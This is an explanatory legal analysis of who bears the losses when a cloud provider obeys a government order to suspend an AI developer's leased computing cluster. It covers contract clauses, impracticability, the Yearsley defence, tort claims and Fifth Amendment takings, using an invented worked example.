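# Liability shields for cloud providers that comply with government orders against customers

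## The order, the parties and the possible lawsuits

A liability shield is a rule that protects someone who obeyed a government order from having to pay damages for doing so. Cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, may need one when a government orders them to stop serving a customer. That customer may be an AI developer, a company that trains or runs AI models on the provider's machines and has usually committed to rent them for years. A binding instruction to cut the developer off (a suspension order) forces the provider to either disobey the government or stop performing its contract. The provider will nearly always obey, and someone must then bear the resulting loss.

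Advanced models need data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, which cost so much to build that many developers rent. The provider can therefore stop a developer's work, and for this reason *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed using providers as enforcers. The United States so far has no halt statute, a law authorising the government to stop an AI training run or deployment. In July 2026, Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reported on a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems deemed capable of catastrophic harm. Cutting the electricity is a poor substitute. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do it quickly within the law, and that if private firms did not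 act voluntarily, the realistic route was through the courts. When a developer rents its cluster, the provider is the firm that can cut access, whether voluntarily or under a court order.

The US government already uses export controls to limit whom cloud providers may serve. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule against remote access to advanced AI chips, to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres to access chips they may not buy, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). A suspension order differs from such a rule because it applies to a single customer in the middle of its lease rather than to a whole class of customers.

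### How a developer rents a cluster

A cluster is a large set of AI chips wired together to work on a single job. The contract for one usually has two parts, a master services agreement with the general terms and an order form under it that sets the machines, the period and the price. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, is a useful example because CoreWeave specialises in AI and the contract is on public file with the US securities regulator. The agreement provides for "reserved instances", meaning exclusive use of a stated amount and type of computing equipment. The alternative is on-demand capacity, which customers pay for as they use it.

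Providers normally sell reserved capacity on take-or-pay terms. The customer owes the fee for all the reserved capacity over the whole period, whether or not it uses the machines, and may have paid part in advance. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, the company's committed contracts ran for about five years on average, and at the end of 2025 it had $60.7 billion of contracted business still to deliver. CoreWeave finances the machines mainly with debt backed by those contracts. If a provider financed this way forgives two months of fees, it still owes its lenders the payments for those months.

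The developer owns its data but not the hardware. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta gives the customer no right, title or interest in the systems, even the ones reserved for it. This lack of ownership matters when a developer argues that the government took its property.

When the provider cuts access, every running job stops. A training run keeps its latest state in the machines' memory, and developers periodically save that state to storage as a checkpoint. A sudden stop destroys any work done since the last checkpoint. With a few hours' notice, the developer can save its work and lose almost nothing. The machines then sit idle. The provider cannot easily rent them to someone else, because it has promised them exclusively to the developer and the order might soon end. Both CoreWeave agreements allow the company to rent reserved servers to others after a customer breaches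 the agreement and fails to fix the breach, but a suspension order is not in itself a breach by the customer.

### An invented example

The following figures are invented. A developer leases a cluster for 36 months at $50 million a month, or $1.8 billion in all. During the lease a federal agency orders the provider to stop serving the developer, and it withdraws the order two months later. Three sums are then in dispute:

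- $100 million in fees for the two months in which the cluster stood idle
- $30 million of computation that the developer has to do again
- $400 million of revenue that the developer says it lost

Real leases can be larger than the one in this example. Bloomberg Law's *Cloud Provider CoreWeave Inks $11.9 Billion Contract With OpenAI* (2025) described a five-year deal that works out at just under $200 million a month, and by September 2025 CoreWeave (2025) put its total contracts with OpenAI at about $22.4 billion. The $30 million in lost work would pay for eighteen days of the entire cluster at the lease price. Developers normally leave far less time than that between checkpoints, so the example assumes that the stop came without warning and that some of the saved copies were lost along with the live work. The $400 million is the least certain figure because it is the developer's own estimate,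 and it measures revenue rather than profit.

Any liability shield should be judged by who ends up paying each of these sums. Before any statute applies, the contract initially allocates them, and the two CoreWeave contracts do this differently.

Under CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI, the provider may suspend service without being in breach when it has to comply with a legally binding demand from a regulatory agency with oversight authority over it, but only for as long as compliance requires. It must notify the customer at once, unless the law forbids that, and use its best efforts to resume. OpenAI owes no fees for the missing service unless OpenAI's own breach of the agreement was the sole cause of the suspension. On those terms, the provider bears the $100 million loss. The contract also has a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents performance,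 and which lists government actions among such events. If that kind of interruption lasts thirty days in a row, as a two-month stop would, OpenAI may end the affected order form and recover the prepaid fees for service it never received.

Meta's contract with CoreWeave is more favourable to the provider. CoreWeave may suspend Meta's service "without incurring obligation or liability" if a governmental order requires it, and the suspension clause contains nothing about fees. A provider with the same clause and a take-or-pay order form could argue that the developer still owes the $100 million.

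A developer would have little hope of recovering the $400 million under either contract. Both exclude claims for lost revenue and cap each side's total liability, though CoreWeave redacted the cap amounts in the public copies. The OpenAI contract lifts the exclusion for wilful misconduct and gross negligence, so a developer on such terms has a strong reason to describe the shut-off as one or the other.

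### Who could sue whom

| Claimant | Defendant | What the claimant wants |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider | The $100 million in fees back, plus the $30 million and the $400 million, for breach of contract or for a tort (a civil wrong outside contract) |
| Provider | Developer | The $100 million, if the developer has withheld it |
| Developer's customers | Provider, or the developer itself | Their losses while the developer's service was down |
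| Other tenants of the provider | Provider | Their losses, if the shut-off reached their machines too |
| Developer | Government | A ruling that sets the order aside, or compensation |
| Provider | Government | The same, or repayment of what it had to pay others |

The developer's customers have no contract with the provider, so American courts usually won't let them recover purely financial losses caused by the provider's negligence. They have a better claim against the developer, whose service they were paying for. The developer may then be able to pass some of that liability back to the provider. In the OpenAI agreement, CoreWeave promises to indemnify OpenAI (cover its costs) when a third party sues OpenAI over an alleged breach by CoreWeave. If the suspension went further than the contract allowed, a provider with such a clause could have to pay for the customers' losses.

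Other tenants are in a stronger position, because they do have contracts with the provider and the order did not mention them. The provider's excuse, that the government made it stop, covers only what the government required. Cutting off more services or customers than the order requires, or for longer, is over-compliance. This is an understandable reaction to a vague order with heavy penalties. Hengesbaugh's *Thought for the week* recounts, for example, that in June 2026 a developer under a Commerce Department order about foreign nationals' access to two of its models switched them off for all its customers.

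A suit against the government can seek either to set aside an unlawful order or to recover money. Setting the order aside gets the machines running again but does not by itself pay for the two lost months. To recover money, the developer needs a law under which the United States has agreed to pay. The obvious candidate is the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The provider could bring the same claim for its own loss if the contract cancelled the fees, but it may hesitate to sue an agency that will still be regulating it next year.

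### Why a takings claim goes to the government

The developer cannot simply sue the provider for the taking, even though the provider is the one that cuts it off. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940) explains why. A company under contract to the federal government built dikes in the Missouri River to improve navigation. The diverted current carried away perhaps 95 acres of the Yearsleys' farmland, and the family sued the company. The Court did not decide whether this was a taking, but reasoned that if it was, the government had impliedly promised to pay for it and had provided a court where the owners could collect. Because that constitutional remedy against the government was complete, there was no ground for holding liable an agent that had only carried out the government's instructions. An agent would still be liable if it exceeded its authority or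 if the government had no power to grant that authority.

The contractor in *Yearsley* differs from a cloud provider in two ways. First, the contractor could have refused the government's job of building dikes, but a provider under a binding order must comply. This favors protecting the provider, since it seems harsh to treat it worse than a volunteer. Second, the contractor had promised the Yearsleys nothing, whereas the provider has signed a lease with the developer. So even if *Yearsley* protects a compelled provider against a claim that it took property, it does not obviously protect the provider against a claim for breach of contract. A company that merely complies with regulation also may not be acting as the government's agent at all.

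### How each kind of shield would end the same lawsuit

Suppose the developer sues the provider for the full $530 million, in New York, where both CoreWeave contracts send their disputes.

If the provider has an immunity, the suit against it should end before trial. In its strongest form, an immunity is a right not to stand trial, so the provider asks the judge to dismiss the suit at the outset and can usually appeal immediately if the judge refuses. If the suit is dismissed, the provider pays only its legal fees. The developer bears the whole loss unless another law gives it a claim against the government.

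A defence also eliminates the provider's liability, but only once the provider has proved that it met the conditions. It may have to hand over its internal messages about the order and show, perhaps at a trial, that it shut down exactly what the agency ordered. The Supreme Court explained the difference between a defence and an immunity in *GEO Group v. Menocal* (February 2026, reproduced by FindLaw). GEO ran an immigration detention centre for the government, and detainees sued over its policies of making them clean the common areas without pay and offering them a dollar a day for voluntary work such as cooking and laundry. The company said *Yearsley* made it immune. The Court held that *Yearsley* provides a defence on the merits, because it protects a contractor only when the contractor acted lawfully. GEO therefore had to wait for a final judgment before it could appeal the trial judge's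 refusal to apply *Yearsley*. The lead plaintiff had been in the centre in 2014, and twelve years later the case still had not gone to trial. A provider that has only a defence can expect years of litigation, even if it wins.

Justice Alito agreed with the result but found the majority's test too simple. He pointed out that qualified immunity, which protects individual officials, is an immunity from suit even though it often depends on whether the official broke the law. The line between the two kinds of shield is less clear than the majority opinion suggests, so a legislature that wants to spare providers a trial would be wise to say so explicitly.

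Under discharge, the law treats the provider's contractual duty to supply the cluster as ended, or as satisfied, for the two months of the order. The provider has therefore not breached the contract and owes no damages for breach, which defeats the contract claims for $30 million and $400 million. Discharge does not settle the $100 million, because the developer may or may not have to keep paying for machines the provider is excused from supplying. The OpenAI contract has much the same effect by agreement and deals with the fee question separately, as a careful drafter would.

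With an indemnity, the lawsuit goes ahead and the developer may well win. Suppose the court awards it $130 million for the fees and the lost computation. The provider pays the developer, then claims the money from the government, which has promised to reimburse it. The developer is compensated for those two losses, but the provider has had to fight the case and pay the award up front. The provider also depends on the government to repay it promptly, and it recovers its own legal fees only if the wording of the indemnity covers them.

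If the law makes a claim against the state the exclusive remedy, the court dismisses the developer's suit against the provider, and the developer can seek compensation from the government instead. In *Yearsley* the U.S. Supreme Court drew on an existing model from patent law. A 1910 statute let patent owners claim compensation when the government used their inventions without a licence, but later decisions read it narrowly. Congress then amended it so that the owner could recover its "entire" compensation from the United States, and in return the contractor that had made the goods was not liable for the infringement. A similar clause for suspension orders would remove the provider from the case. How much of the $530 million the developer recovered would then depend on what Congress counted as compensation, and Congress would find the $400 million in lost revenue hardest to accept.

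## Breach-of-contract and tort claims by the suspended developer

To win a claim for breach of contract, the developer must show that the provider promised to provide service and stopped without a valid excuse. Most cloud contracts have a clause that excuses the provider when it complies with a government order. If a contract has no such clause, or the clause doesn't cover the order, general contract law may excuse the provider. The developer may also sue in tort, mainly to avoid the contract's limits on liability.

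### Standard cloud terms

Customers without much bargaining power rent on the provider's published terms. When a suspension order arrives, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, could rely on either of two clauses in its Customer Agreement (AWS, 2026). It may suspend a customer immediately on notice if the customer's use of the service could expose Amazon to liability, and an order backed by penalties arguably meets that test. It may also terminate the customer's account immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". A request need not be legally binding, so a developer on these terms could lose its account without any official having used a legal power.

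Termination also puts the developer's data at risk, possibly including checkpoints and finished models. A departing customer normally has 30 days to retrieve its files, but not when Amazon terminates at a government's request. The agreement makes customers responsible for their own backups, so a developer that kept its only copies on Amazon's machines would have little basis for a contract claim over their loss.

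During a suspension, the customer still owes any fees it incurs that Amazon chooses to bill. This costs an on-demand customer little because it isn't running anything, but a customer that has committed to reserved capacity would probably keep paying. A suspended customer receives no service credits, the discounts that providers give when uptime falls below a promised level. It must also pay "without setoff or counterclaim", so a developer with a good claim has to pay first and seek the money back later. If its contract is with Amazon's US company, it must bring that claim before an arbitrator rather than a judge.

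The agreement's force majeure clause excuses any failure caused by "acts or orders of government", except a failure to pay. If Amazon is still liable, it owes nothing for lost profits, revenues or customers, for the value of the customer's content, or for the unavailability of the service. Its total liability is capped at what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous twelve months. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' online terms, found the same cap in a version dated 14 August 2026.

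Other large providers' terms are similar. According to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud may suspend a customer when the law requires it or a government body requests it, and its liability is capped at the greater of $500 or the previous twelve months' fees. Microsoft and Oracle also used a twelve-month measure for their caps in their pre-2026 standard agreements. Oracle's force majeure clause in those agreements expressly covered a government's cancellation of an export licence. It let either side cancel the affected order after thirty days, but the customer still had to pay.

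### Negotiated leases

A developer that rents a whole cluster can bargain for better terms. Unlike Amazon's terms, CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI prohibits the provider from suspending service by default, with a short list of exceptions. An official's request is not one of them, and a law enforcement order qualifies only if it expressly requires the suspension. CoreWeave must also share what it knows about the cause.

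The agreement between CoreWeave and Meta gives the provider wider discretion, but its force majeure clause, which covers acts of government, gives Meta some protection on fees. Once such an event has lasted for a certain period, Meta no longer owes fees for the missing service. The public copy omits the length of that period. Suppose it is thirty days and the developer in the running example has the same clause. The developer would owe about $50 million of the $100 million if the relief begins only on day 31, and nothing if it reaches back to the first day. If the waiting period were longer than two months, the developer would owe the full amount. The provider could also argue that its separate right to suspend "without incurring obligation or liability" applies instead, and that fees remain due throughout the suspension.

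| Contract | When the provider may stop | Fees during a stop | Limits on damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS standard terms | Possible liability for the provider; termination on a government request | Customer pays what Amazon bills | No lost profits or revenues; cap of twelve months' fees |
| Google Cloud, per ConductAtlas | Legal requirement or government request | No general duty to refund on termination | Cap of twelve months' fees or $500, whichever is greater |
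| CoreWeave with OpenAI | Binding demand from a regulator with authority over the provider | Cancelled, unless the customer's breach was the sole cause | No lost revenues; undisclosed cap; neither applies to wilful misconduct or gross negligence |
| CoreWeave with Meta | Government order that requires it | Cancelled only after an undisclosed period of force majeure | No lost profits or revenues; undisclosed cap |

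Termination rights vary as much as suspension rights. SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), describes agreements under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, but either side may terminate on 90 days' notice. A provider with that right can drop a customer that keeps attracting government orders. If it left without notice, it could argue that it owed damages for only 90 days of service, because it could have lawfully ended the contract by then. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave is more secure. The public text lets CoreWeave terminate only for cause, and CoreWeave cannot terminate even if OpenAI uses the service unlawfully. Its remedy is to have OpenAI cover the resulting third-party claims.

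Both of CoreWeave's contracts require the provider to obey the law, so a provider could argue that ignoring the order would have breached the contract. This argument depends on the order being valid. The OpenAI agreement lets the provider suspend service to comply with a "legally binding" demand. If a court later rules that the agency had no power to make the demand, the developer can argue that it was never binding and that the provider had been in breach since the suspension began. The provider would answer that an order binds until a court sets it aside. A drafter could avoid this dispute by covering any order that is valid on its face.

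### When the contract has no clause on government orders

Some orders will fall outside the contract's wording, and some contracts have no relevant clause at all. American courts then turn to the doctrine of impracticability, which excuses a party when an event that both sides had assumed would not happen prevents performance or makes it extremely burdensome. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that courts often follow, sets out the general rule in section 261. The provider has to show that:

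- an event made its performance impracticable
- the event was not its own fault
- both sides had assumed, as a basis of the contract, that the event would not occur

The excuse still fails if the contract or the circumstances show that the provider took on the risk.

Section 264 makes the third point much easier to prove when the event is a government order. If complying with a domestic or foreign order prevents a party from performing, the law treats the order as an event that both sides had assumed would not occur. The excuse covers only what the order requires. A provider that is ordered to stop one training run but closes the developer's whole account is excused only for stopping that run.

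According to the official comment on section 264, a party can rely on an order that a court later strikes down if it acted in good faith, which includes trying to avoid the order's application "where appropriate". A provider might meet this requirement by asking the agency what the order covers and whether the developer may save its work first. It is less clear that the provider must challenge the order in court. A large company with its own lawyers might have to do more than a small one, especially if the order is obviously defective.

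Whether the provider was at fault depends on how the order came about. If the agency acted because the provider had ignored export rules or failed to check who its customer was, the provider is at fault and loses the excuse. It also loses the excuse if it helped bring about the order.

Under section 269, a temporary obstacle suspends the provider's duty but does not end it. When the agency withdraws its order after two months, the provider must reconnect the developer and supply the remaining term. It is excused only if the delay has made later performance materially more burdensome, which is unlikely when two months out of 36 have passed and the machines are still in place. If the provider takes two weeks longer than necessary to restore service, it is in breach for those two weeks, which are worth about $23 million in fees.

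The claim for fees is harder to resolve. Ordinarily a customer need not pay for something it did not receive, even when the supplier had a good excuse, and section 272 lets it recover money it paid in advance. Under that rule, the developer would get its $100 million back. But section 267 makes an exception when the customer has accepted the risk of paying regardless, and a provider would argue that the developer did so by agreeing to a take-or-pay clause. The developer's best reply is that take-or-pay makes it bear the risk of not needing the machines, but that the provider must still make them available. In most leases, the wording of the order form would settle the point. Where it doesn't, section 272 also allows a court to grant relief "as justice requires", so a judge could split the $100 million between the two equally blameless parties, though American courts have rarely used that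 power.

### Whether rented computing counts as goods

The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that nearly every state has adopted, protects the provider more strongly when the contract is for goods. Under section 2-615, a seller does not breach the contract if it fails to deliver because of good-faith compliance with a government order, "whether or not it later proves to be invalid". This protection for invalid orders is in the statute itself, whereas the Restatement includes it only in a comment. To qualify, the seller must notify the buyer promptly and, if it can still supply part of what it promised, divide that fairly among its customers.

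Article 2 of the UCC covers sales, and the developer does not buy the servers. Article 2A, on leases, is a closer fit. It applies when someone transfers the right to possess and use goods for a period, and section 2A-405 gives lessors almost the same excuse as section 2-615. Servers are movable, and a developer with reserved instances has exclusive use of specific equipment. However, the provider keeps the machines in its own building, where it powers, cools and repairs them. Both of CoreWeave's agreements call what the customer receives "services". A court would probably treat the arrangement as a services contract and apply the common law, perhaps borrowing from the UCC by analogy.

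Whether the contract is a lease of goods matters most for fees. Under section 2A-406, a lessee facing a long delay can usually either end the lease or keep it and pay less rent to account for what it did not receive. A developer might therefore argue that it has a lease of goods, even though this would strengthen the provider's excuse for not performing.

### Whether an order is still unforeseen

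Impracticability is meant for events that the parties did not plan for, and suspension orders became easier to foresee in 2026. Hengesbaugh, writing for the law firm Baker McKenzie, called the Commerce Department's order of 12 June unexpected but advised companies to plan for losing access to AI models and for more such orders. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have seen government intervention coming, and he predicted that it would happen again within weeks. A developer's lawyer could cite both articles to argue that a provider signing a lease in July 2026 knew the risk and could have asked for a clause covering it.

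This argument is weak under the Restatement. Section 264 does not require the provider to prove that it failed to foresee the order, and under a comment on section 261, even a foreseen event can be one that the parties assumed would not happen. People often leave unlikely events out of a contract because negotiating over them would take too long. Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code likewise lists good-faith compliance with an order as a separate ground of excuse, though under its official comment a seller that had assumed the risk is not excused.

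New York courts are stricter, and New York law governs both of CoreWeave's contracts. In *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets* (1987), the operator of a roller-skating rink could no longer obtain the liability insurance that its lease required. New York's highest court refused to excuse the operator, because impossibility is a defense only when it results from an event that the parties could not have foreseen or guarded against in the contract. The case did not involve a government order, but a developer would cite it against any provider that signed a contract without a suspension clause after June 2026. The argument would be much weaker against a provider that signed in 2023.

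An express clause largely removes the problem. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court held that a party can rely on an event specifically named in its contract even if the event was foreseeable. But the force majeure clause in CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI lists "government actions or restrictions, or any other similar unforeseeable event", and a developer could argue that "unforeseeable" applies to the government actions too. The separate suspension clause for regulators' demands has no such wording, so the provider would do better to rely on that.

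### Tort claims

A developer may also sue in tort, hoping to escape the contract's exclusions or because it suffered harm that the order did not require. In New York, a breach of contract can support a tort claim only if the provider also violated a legal duty independent of the contract, as the state's highest court held in *Clark-Fitzpatrick v. Long Island Rail Road* (1987).

The developer would have a weak claim for interference with contract. The provider cannot commit this tort against its own contract with the developer because it is a party to that contract. The developer might claim instead that the provider interfered with the developer's contracts with its customers. In New York, the developer would have to show that the provider intentionally caused those customers to breach their contracts without justification. The customers did not breach their contracts when the developer failed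 to deliver. Obeying a government order would also be a strong justification.

Claims over data are more promising. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2007), Nationwide ended its relationship with an insurance agent and took back the computer system he had leased from it, which cut him off from his business and personal records. New York's highest court decided that electronic records can be the subject of conversion, the tort of wrongfully taking or keeping someone's property. A provider that refuses to release checkpoints could face the same claim if the order forbids only further computing. If the order also freezes the data, the provider has a defence for as long as the freeze lasts.

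A careless shutdown may cause the $30 million loss in the running example. Suppose the order gave the provider 24 hours, but the provider cut the power after ten minutes, before the developer could save its work. The order did not cause that loss. The developer could claim negligence, but courts are reluctant to let one party to a contract recover purely financial losses from the other in negligence. Both of CoreWeave's agreements also apply their limits on liability to tort claims.

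The developer therefore needs to prove more than ordinary negligence. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a fire-alarm case, New York's highest court refused to enforce a limit on liability for gross negligence, which it described as conduct that "smacks of intentional wrongdoing". The rule applies even if the contract has no exception for gross negligence. AWS accepts that its cap does not apply where the law forbids such limits, and its agreement lifts the limits for gross negligence and wilful misconduct for customers in the European Union.

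A deliberate shut-off is not automatically wilful misconduct. In *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), the same court held that an exception for "willful acts" in a software contract covered truly harmful, culpable conduct, but not a supplier's intentional breach for financial reasons. A provider that switches off a cluster because an agency told it to is less culpable than that supplier. That might change if the provider knew the order did not cover the developer and used it as a pretext to free the machines for a higher-paying customer.

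### The Yearsley defence

If the developer establishes a tort, the provider may invoke *Yearsley*, which protects it only if the government validly authorised the conduct and the provider stayed within that authority. All the Justices agreed on the result in *GEO Group v. Menocal*, as FBT Gibbons' *A Shield, Not an Escape Hatch* notes, and eight of the nine supported the part of the opinion that treats *Yearsley* as a defence on the merits. The federal government had argued against GEO's claim to immunity.

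Cloud providers could face the same trouble as GEO over the limits of their authority. According to the opinion that FindLaw reproduces, the trial judge found no instruction in GEO's federal contract to adopt the disputed work policies, which GEO had developed itself. The Supreme Court did not review that finding and sent the case back. A suspension order may likewise require a provider to stop serving a customer without specifying how. If the provider cuts the power immediately instead of carrying out an orderly shutdown, the developer will argue that the provider chose the method itself. Written instructions on timing and on what happens to the data would make the provider's defence much stronger.

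If an order later proves invalid, the provider may still be excused for breach of contract, because the Restatement and the UCC both protect good-faith compliance with such an order. But it loses *Yearsley* protection against tort claims, because the government never validly authorised the shut-off. The developer would still have to prove the tort.

It is also uncertain whether *Yearsley* covers a company that the government ordered to act rather than hired, because such a company may not be the government's agent. In *Watson v. Philip Morris* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a cigarette maker was not "acting under" a federal officer merely because it complied with detailed federal regulation. That case concerned a statute on moving lawsuits to federal court, so it does not settle the question. A provider could also distinguish *Watson* by pointing out that an agency ordered it to take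 a specific action against a specific customer. Against a breach-of-contract claim, the provider should rely first on its suspension clause and on impracticability.

### What the developer recovers in the example

Suppose the contract in the running example excludes lost profits and revenues and caps liability at twelve months' fees, or $600 million. The developer's recovery then depends on whether the provider had an excuse and whether the contract has an abatement clause, which cancels the fees while service is down. The amounts below are in millions of dollars and include fees the developer no longer has to pay.

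| Situation | Fees ($100m) | Repeated computation ($30m) | Lost revenue ($400m) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider excused, abatement clause | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Provider excused, take-or-pay and no abatement clause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Provider in breach, abatement clause | 100 | 30 | 0 | 130 |
| Provider in breach, no abatement clause | 100 | 30 | 0 | 130 |
| Gross negligence, exclusion lifted | 100 | 30 | up to 400 | up to 530 |

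When the provider has an excuse, the abatement clause is worth $100 million to the developer. The second row assumes that the court reads the take-or-pay term as covering a government shutdown. If the contract does not put that risk on the developer, the developer recovers the fees under the ordinary rule, even without an abatement clause.

When the provider is in breach, the abatement clause no longer changes the total. The developer paid $100 million for two months of computing and received nothing, so it can claim the value of the missing service as damages. The clause still helps, because the developer can stop paying at once instead of suing for the money years later.

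The developer is less certain to recover the $30 million than the table suggests. It would argue that the cost of repeating work destroyed by the shut-off is a direct loss, but the provider would call the loss indirect because it depends on what the developer was running and when it last saved. The agreement between CoreWeave and Meta also excludes "cover", the cost of buying a substitute, and "business interruption", and either exclusion might apply to the $30 million. The developer could recover even less under AWS's terms, because the exclusion for unavailability of the service might bar both the $30 million and the claim for damages in place of the fees.

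The developer can seek damages for the $400 million in lost revenue only if the exclusion does not apply, and even then it would not receive the full amount. Courts award lost profit rather than lost revenue, and they require the developer to prove that profit with reasonable certainty. If the developer would have spent $250 million to earn that revenue, it could recover $150 million at most.

The cap makes no difference in any of these cases, because even the full $530 million is below $600 million. It matters more early in a lease. Under a cap like Amazon's, which counts only fees already paid, a developer cut off at the start of the third month may have paid $100 million. It could then recover no more than that from the provider, even with a valid claim for $130 million.

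## Takings claims and compensation from the government

If the provider has a valid excuse and the contract still makes the developer pay for the idle cluster, the developer can recover nothing from the provider and will seek compensation from the government instead. A provider that loses its fees under the contract will do the same. Each would rely on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of just compensation for a taking. In the closest cases, courts have mostly ruled against owners whose business the government shut down without taking anything over.

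### Where the claim goes

The Tucker Act lets people sue the United States for money under the Constitution. Claims above $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, where a judge decides them without a jury. Claimants have six years to sue. Appeals go to the Federal Circuit, so that court's interpretation of takings law governs every large claim against the federal government unless the Supreme Court rules otherwise. A successful owner is paid from a standing appropriation for court judgments, so Congress does not need to vote on the payment.

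The Court of Federal Claims can award compensation, but it generally cannot cancel the order. A developer that wants its machines back must go to a federal district court. Under 28 U.S.C. 1500, however, the Court of Federal Claims has no jurisdiction while the claimant has a suit over essentially the same facts pending elsewhere against the United States, or against someone acting under its authority. The developer may have to finish its challenge to the order before it can claim compensation. The government could also argue that a pending suit against the provider blocks the claim, because the provider was acting on federal instructions. The six-year deadline for filing a claim usually leaves enough time to bring the cases one after the other, but the detainees' suit against GEO has already lasted twice that long.

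### What property the government might have taken

| Claimant | Property | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its right to use the cluster under the lease | The government stops performance but does not acquire the right |
| Developer | Data, checkpoints and model weights | The developer still owns them and gets them back |
| Provider | The machines | They stay in its building and under its control |
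| Provider | $100 million in fees | Lost income usually counts as a side effect of regulation |

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They have no physical form, but in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. That case concerned a pesticide maker's test data, which a federal agency could disclose or use in assessing competitors' products. A developer could rely on the ruling if the government published its weights or gave them to a rival. It would lose much less if it only lost access to its weights for two months, because they would still be secret.

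The claim weakens further if the government freezes the weights as evidence. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), prosecutors held a wholesaler's drugs for a criminal case against somebody else until the drugs expired. The wholesaler had done nothing wrong, but the Federal Circuit refused compensation because the government had seized the drugs under its power to enforce the law.

### Orders that close a business or stop a contract

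The Supreme Court's decision in *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc. v. United States* (1923) is a close but unfavorable precedent for the developer's lease. Omnia had a contract to buy 18,000 tons of steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company at below the market price. In October 1917 the government requisitioned Allegheny's entire output of plate for 1918. It told Allegheny not to perform Omnia's contract and threatened to take over the plant if it tried. Omnia claimed a loss of $990,000.

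The Court accepted that the contract was property and that the government would have to pay if it took the contract for public use. But it held that the government had only made performance impossible and had not acquired Omnia's right to enforce the contract. The government owed the steelmaker just compensation rather than the contract price. "Frustration and appropriation are essentially different things," Justice Sutherland wrote. He feared that a different rule would make the government pay for an enormous number of wartime contracts.

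A developer cannot distinguish *Omnia* by arguing that the government singled out its lease, whereas most contracts suffer only as a side effect of wider policy, because officials in *Omnia* also told the supplier not to perform the specific contract at issue. The government in *Omnia* also kept the steel, while an agency that suspends a cluster gets no computing from it.

The developer's better argument is that it had exclusive use of particular machines, which resembles a tenancy more than an order for future goods. Tenants can receive compensation when the government occupies the building they rent, as General Motors did after the government took over part of its leased warehouse during the Second World War. The comparison would be weaker if the contract described "services", as CoreWeave's does, rather than a lease.

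The provider's machines resemble the gold mines in the Supreme Court case *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In October 1942, the War Production Board gave non-essential gold mines sixty days to stop all operations except basic upkeep. It wanted their equipment and skilled workers used to produce copper and other metals needed for the war. The order stayed in force until June 1945. Six companies won in the Court of Claims, the predecessor of today's Court of Federal Claims, and the government estimated that it might owe a total of $30 million to $60 million.

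The Supreme Court reversed. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the government had not occupied, used or taken possession of the mines, and the owners' losses were incidental to lawful regulation of scarce resources. Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that the closure had the same practical effect on the owners as a temporary seizure. A cloud provider with an idle cluster could make the same argument, but it did not persuade the majority even though the mines had been closed for about two and a half years.

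*Central Eureka* leaves some room to argue for compensation. The Court stressed wartime need, and the order covered a whole industry except small mines. A peacetime suspension order puts the entire burden on one developer and its provider. The Court has said that the Takings Clause exists to stop the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens".

How much this helps depends on why the agency acted. If the agency found that the developer's own model was dangerous, a court could compare the order to the destruction of diseased cattle, which *Omnia* lists among the losses the government need not pay for. The developer has a better argument if it did nothing risky and the agency simply wanted to reduce demand for scarce chips or electricity.

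### When the government takes control

Owners have much stronger takings claims when the government takes possession of their property. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the government had seized coal mines in 1943 to avert a national strike, flown the American flag over them, and required the managers to run them on its behalf. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking and awarded Pewee just over $2,200 for an operating loss caused by a wage increase the government had imposed. The Court gave more weight to physical control than to the size of the loss, so Pewee recovered something even though it could keep working its mine, while the owners of the gold mines that shut down completely recovered nothing.

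*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) extended this protection to owners who remain in possession. California required farms to admit union organisers for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Supreme Court found a physical taking because the state had appropriated the farms' right to keep people out. An owner claiming a physical taking need not show a severe loss. The government must pay for what it takes, even if the taking is temporary.

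In *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit applied *Cedar Point* to landlords. For nearly a year during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped them from evicting tenants for unpaid rent. The court held that landlords could claim a physical taking because the government had forced them to keep housing people they had a right to remove. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Won't Be Taking on This Takings Case* describes a conflicting ruling from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, and notes that the Supreme Court declined to review it.

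An ordinary suspension order does the opposite of the eviction ban. It makes the provider put out a paying tenant, so nobody occupies the provider's property against its will. The provider would have a stronger physical claim if the order went further:

- The agency runs its own jobs on the idle cluster.
- The agency makes the provider store the developer's files for months without payment.
- The agency stations its staff in the data centre to watch the machines, although *Cedar Point* left most ordinary safety inspections alone.

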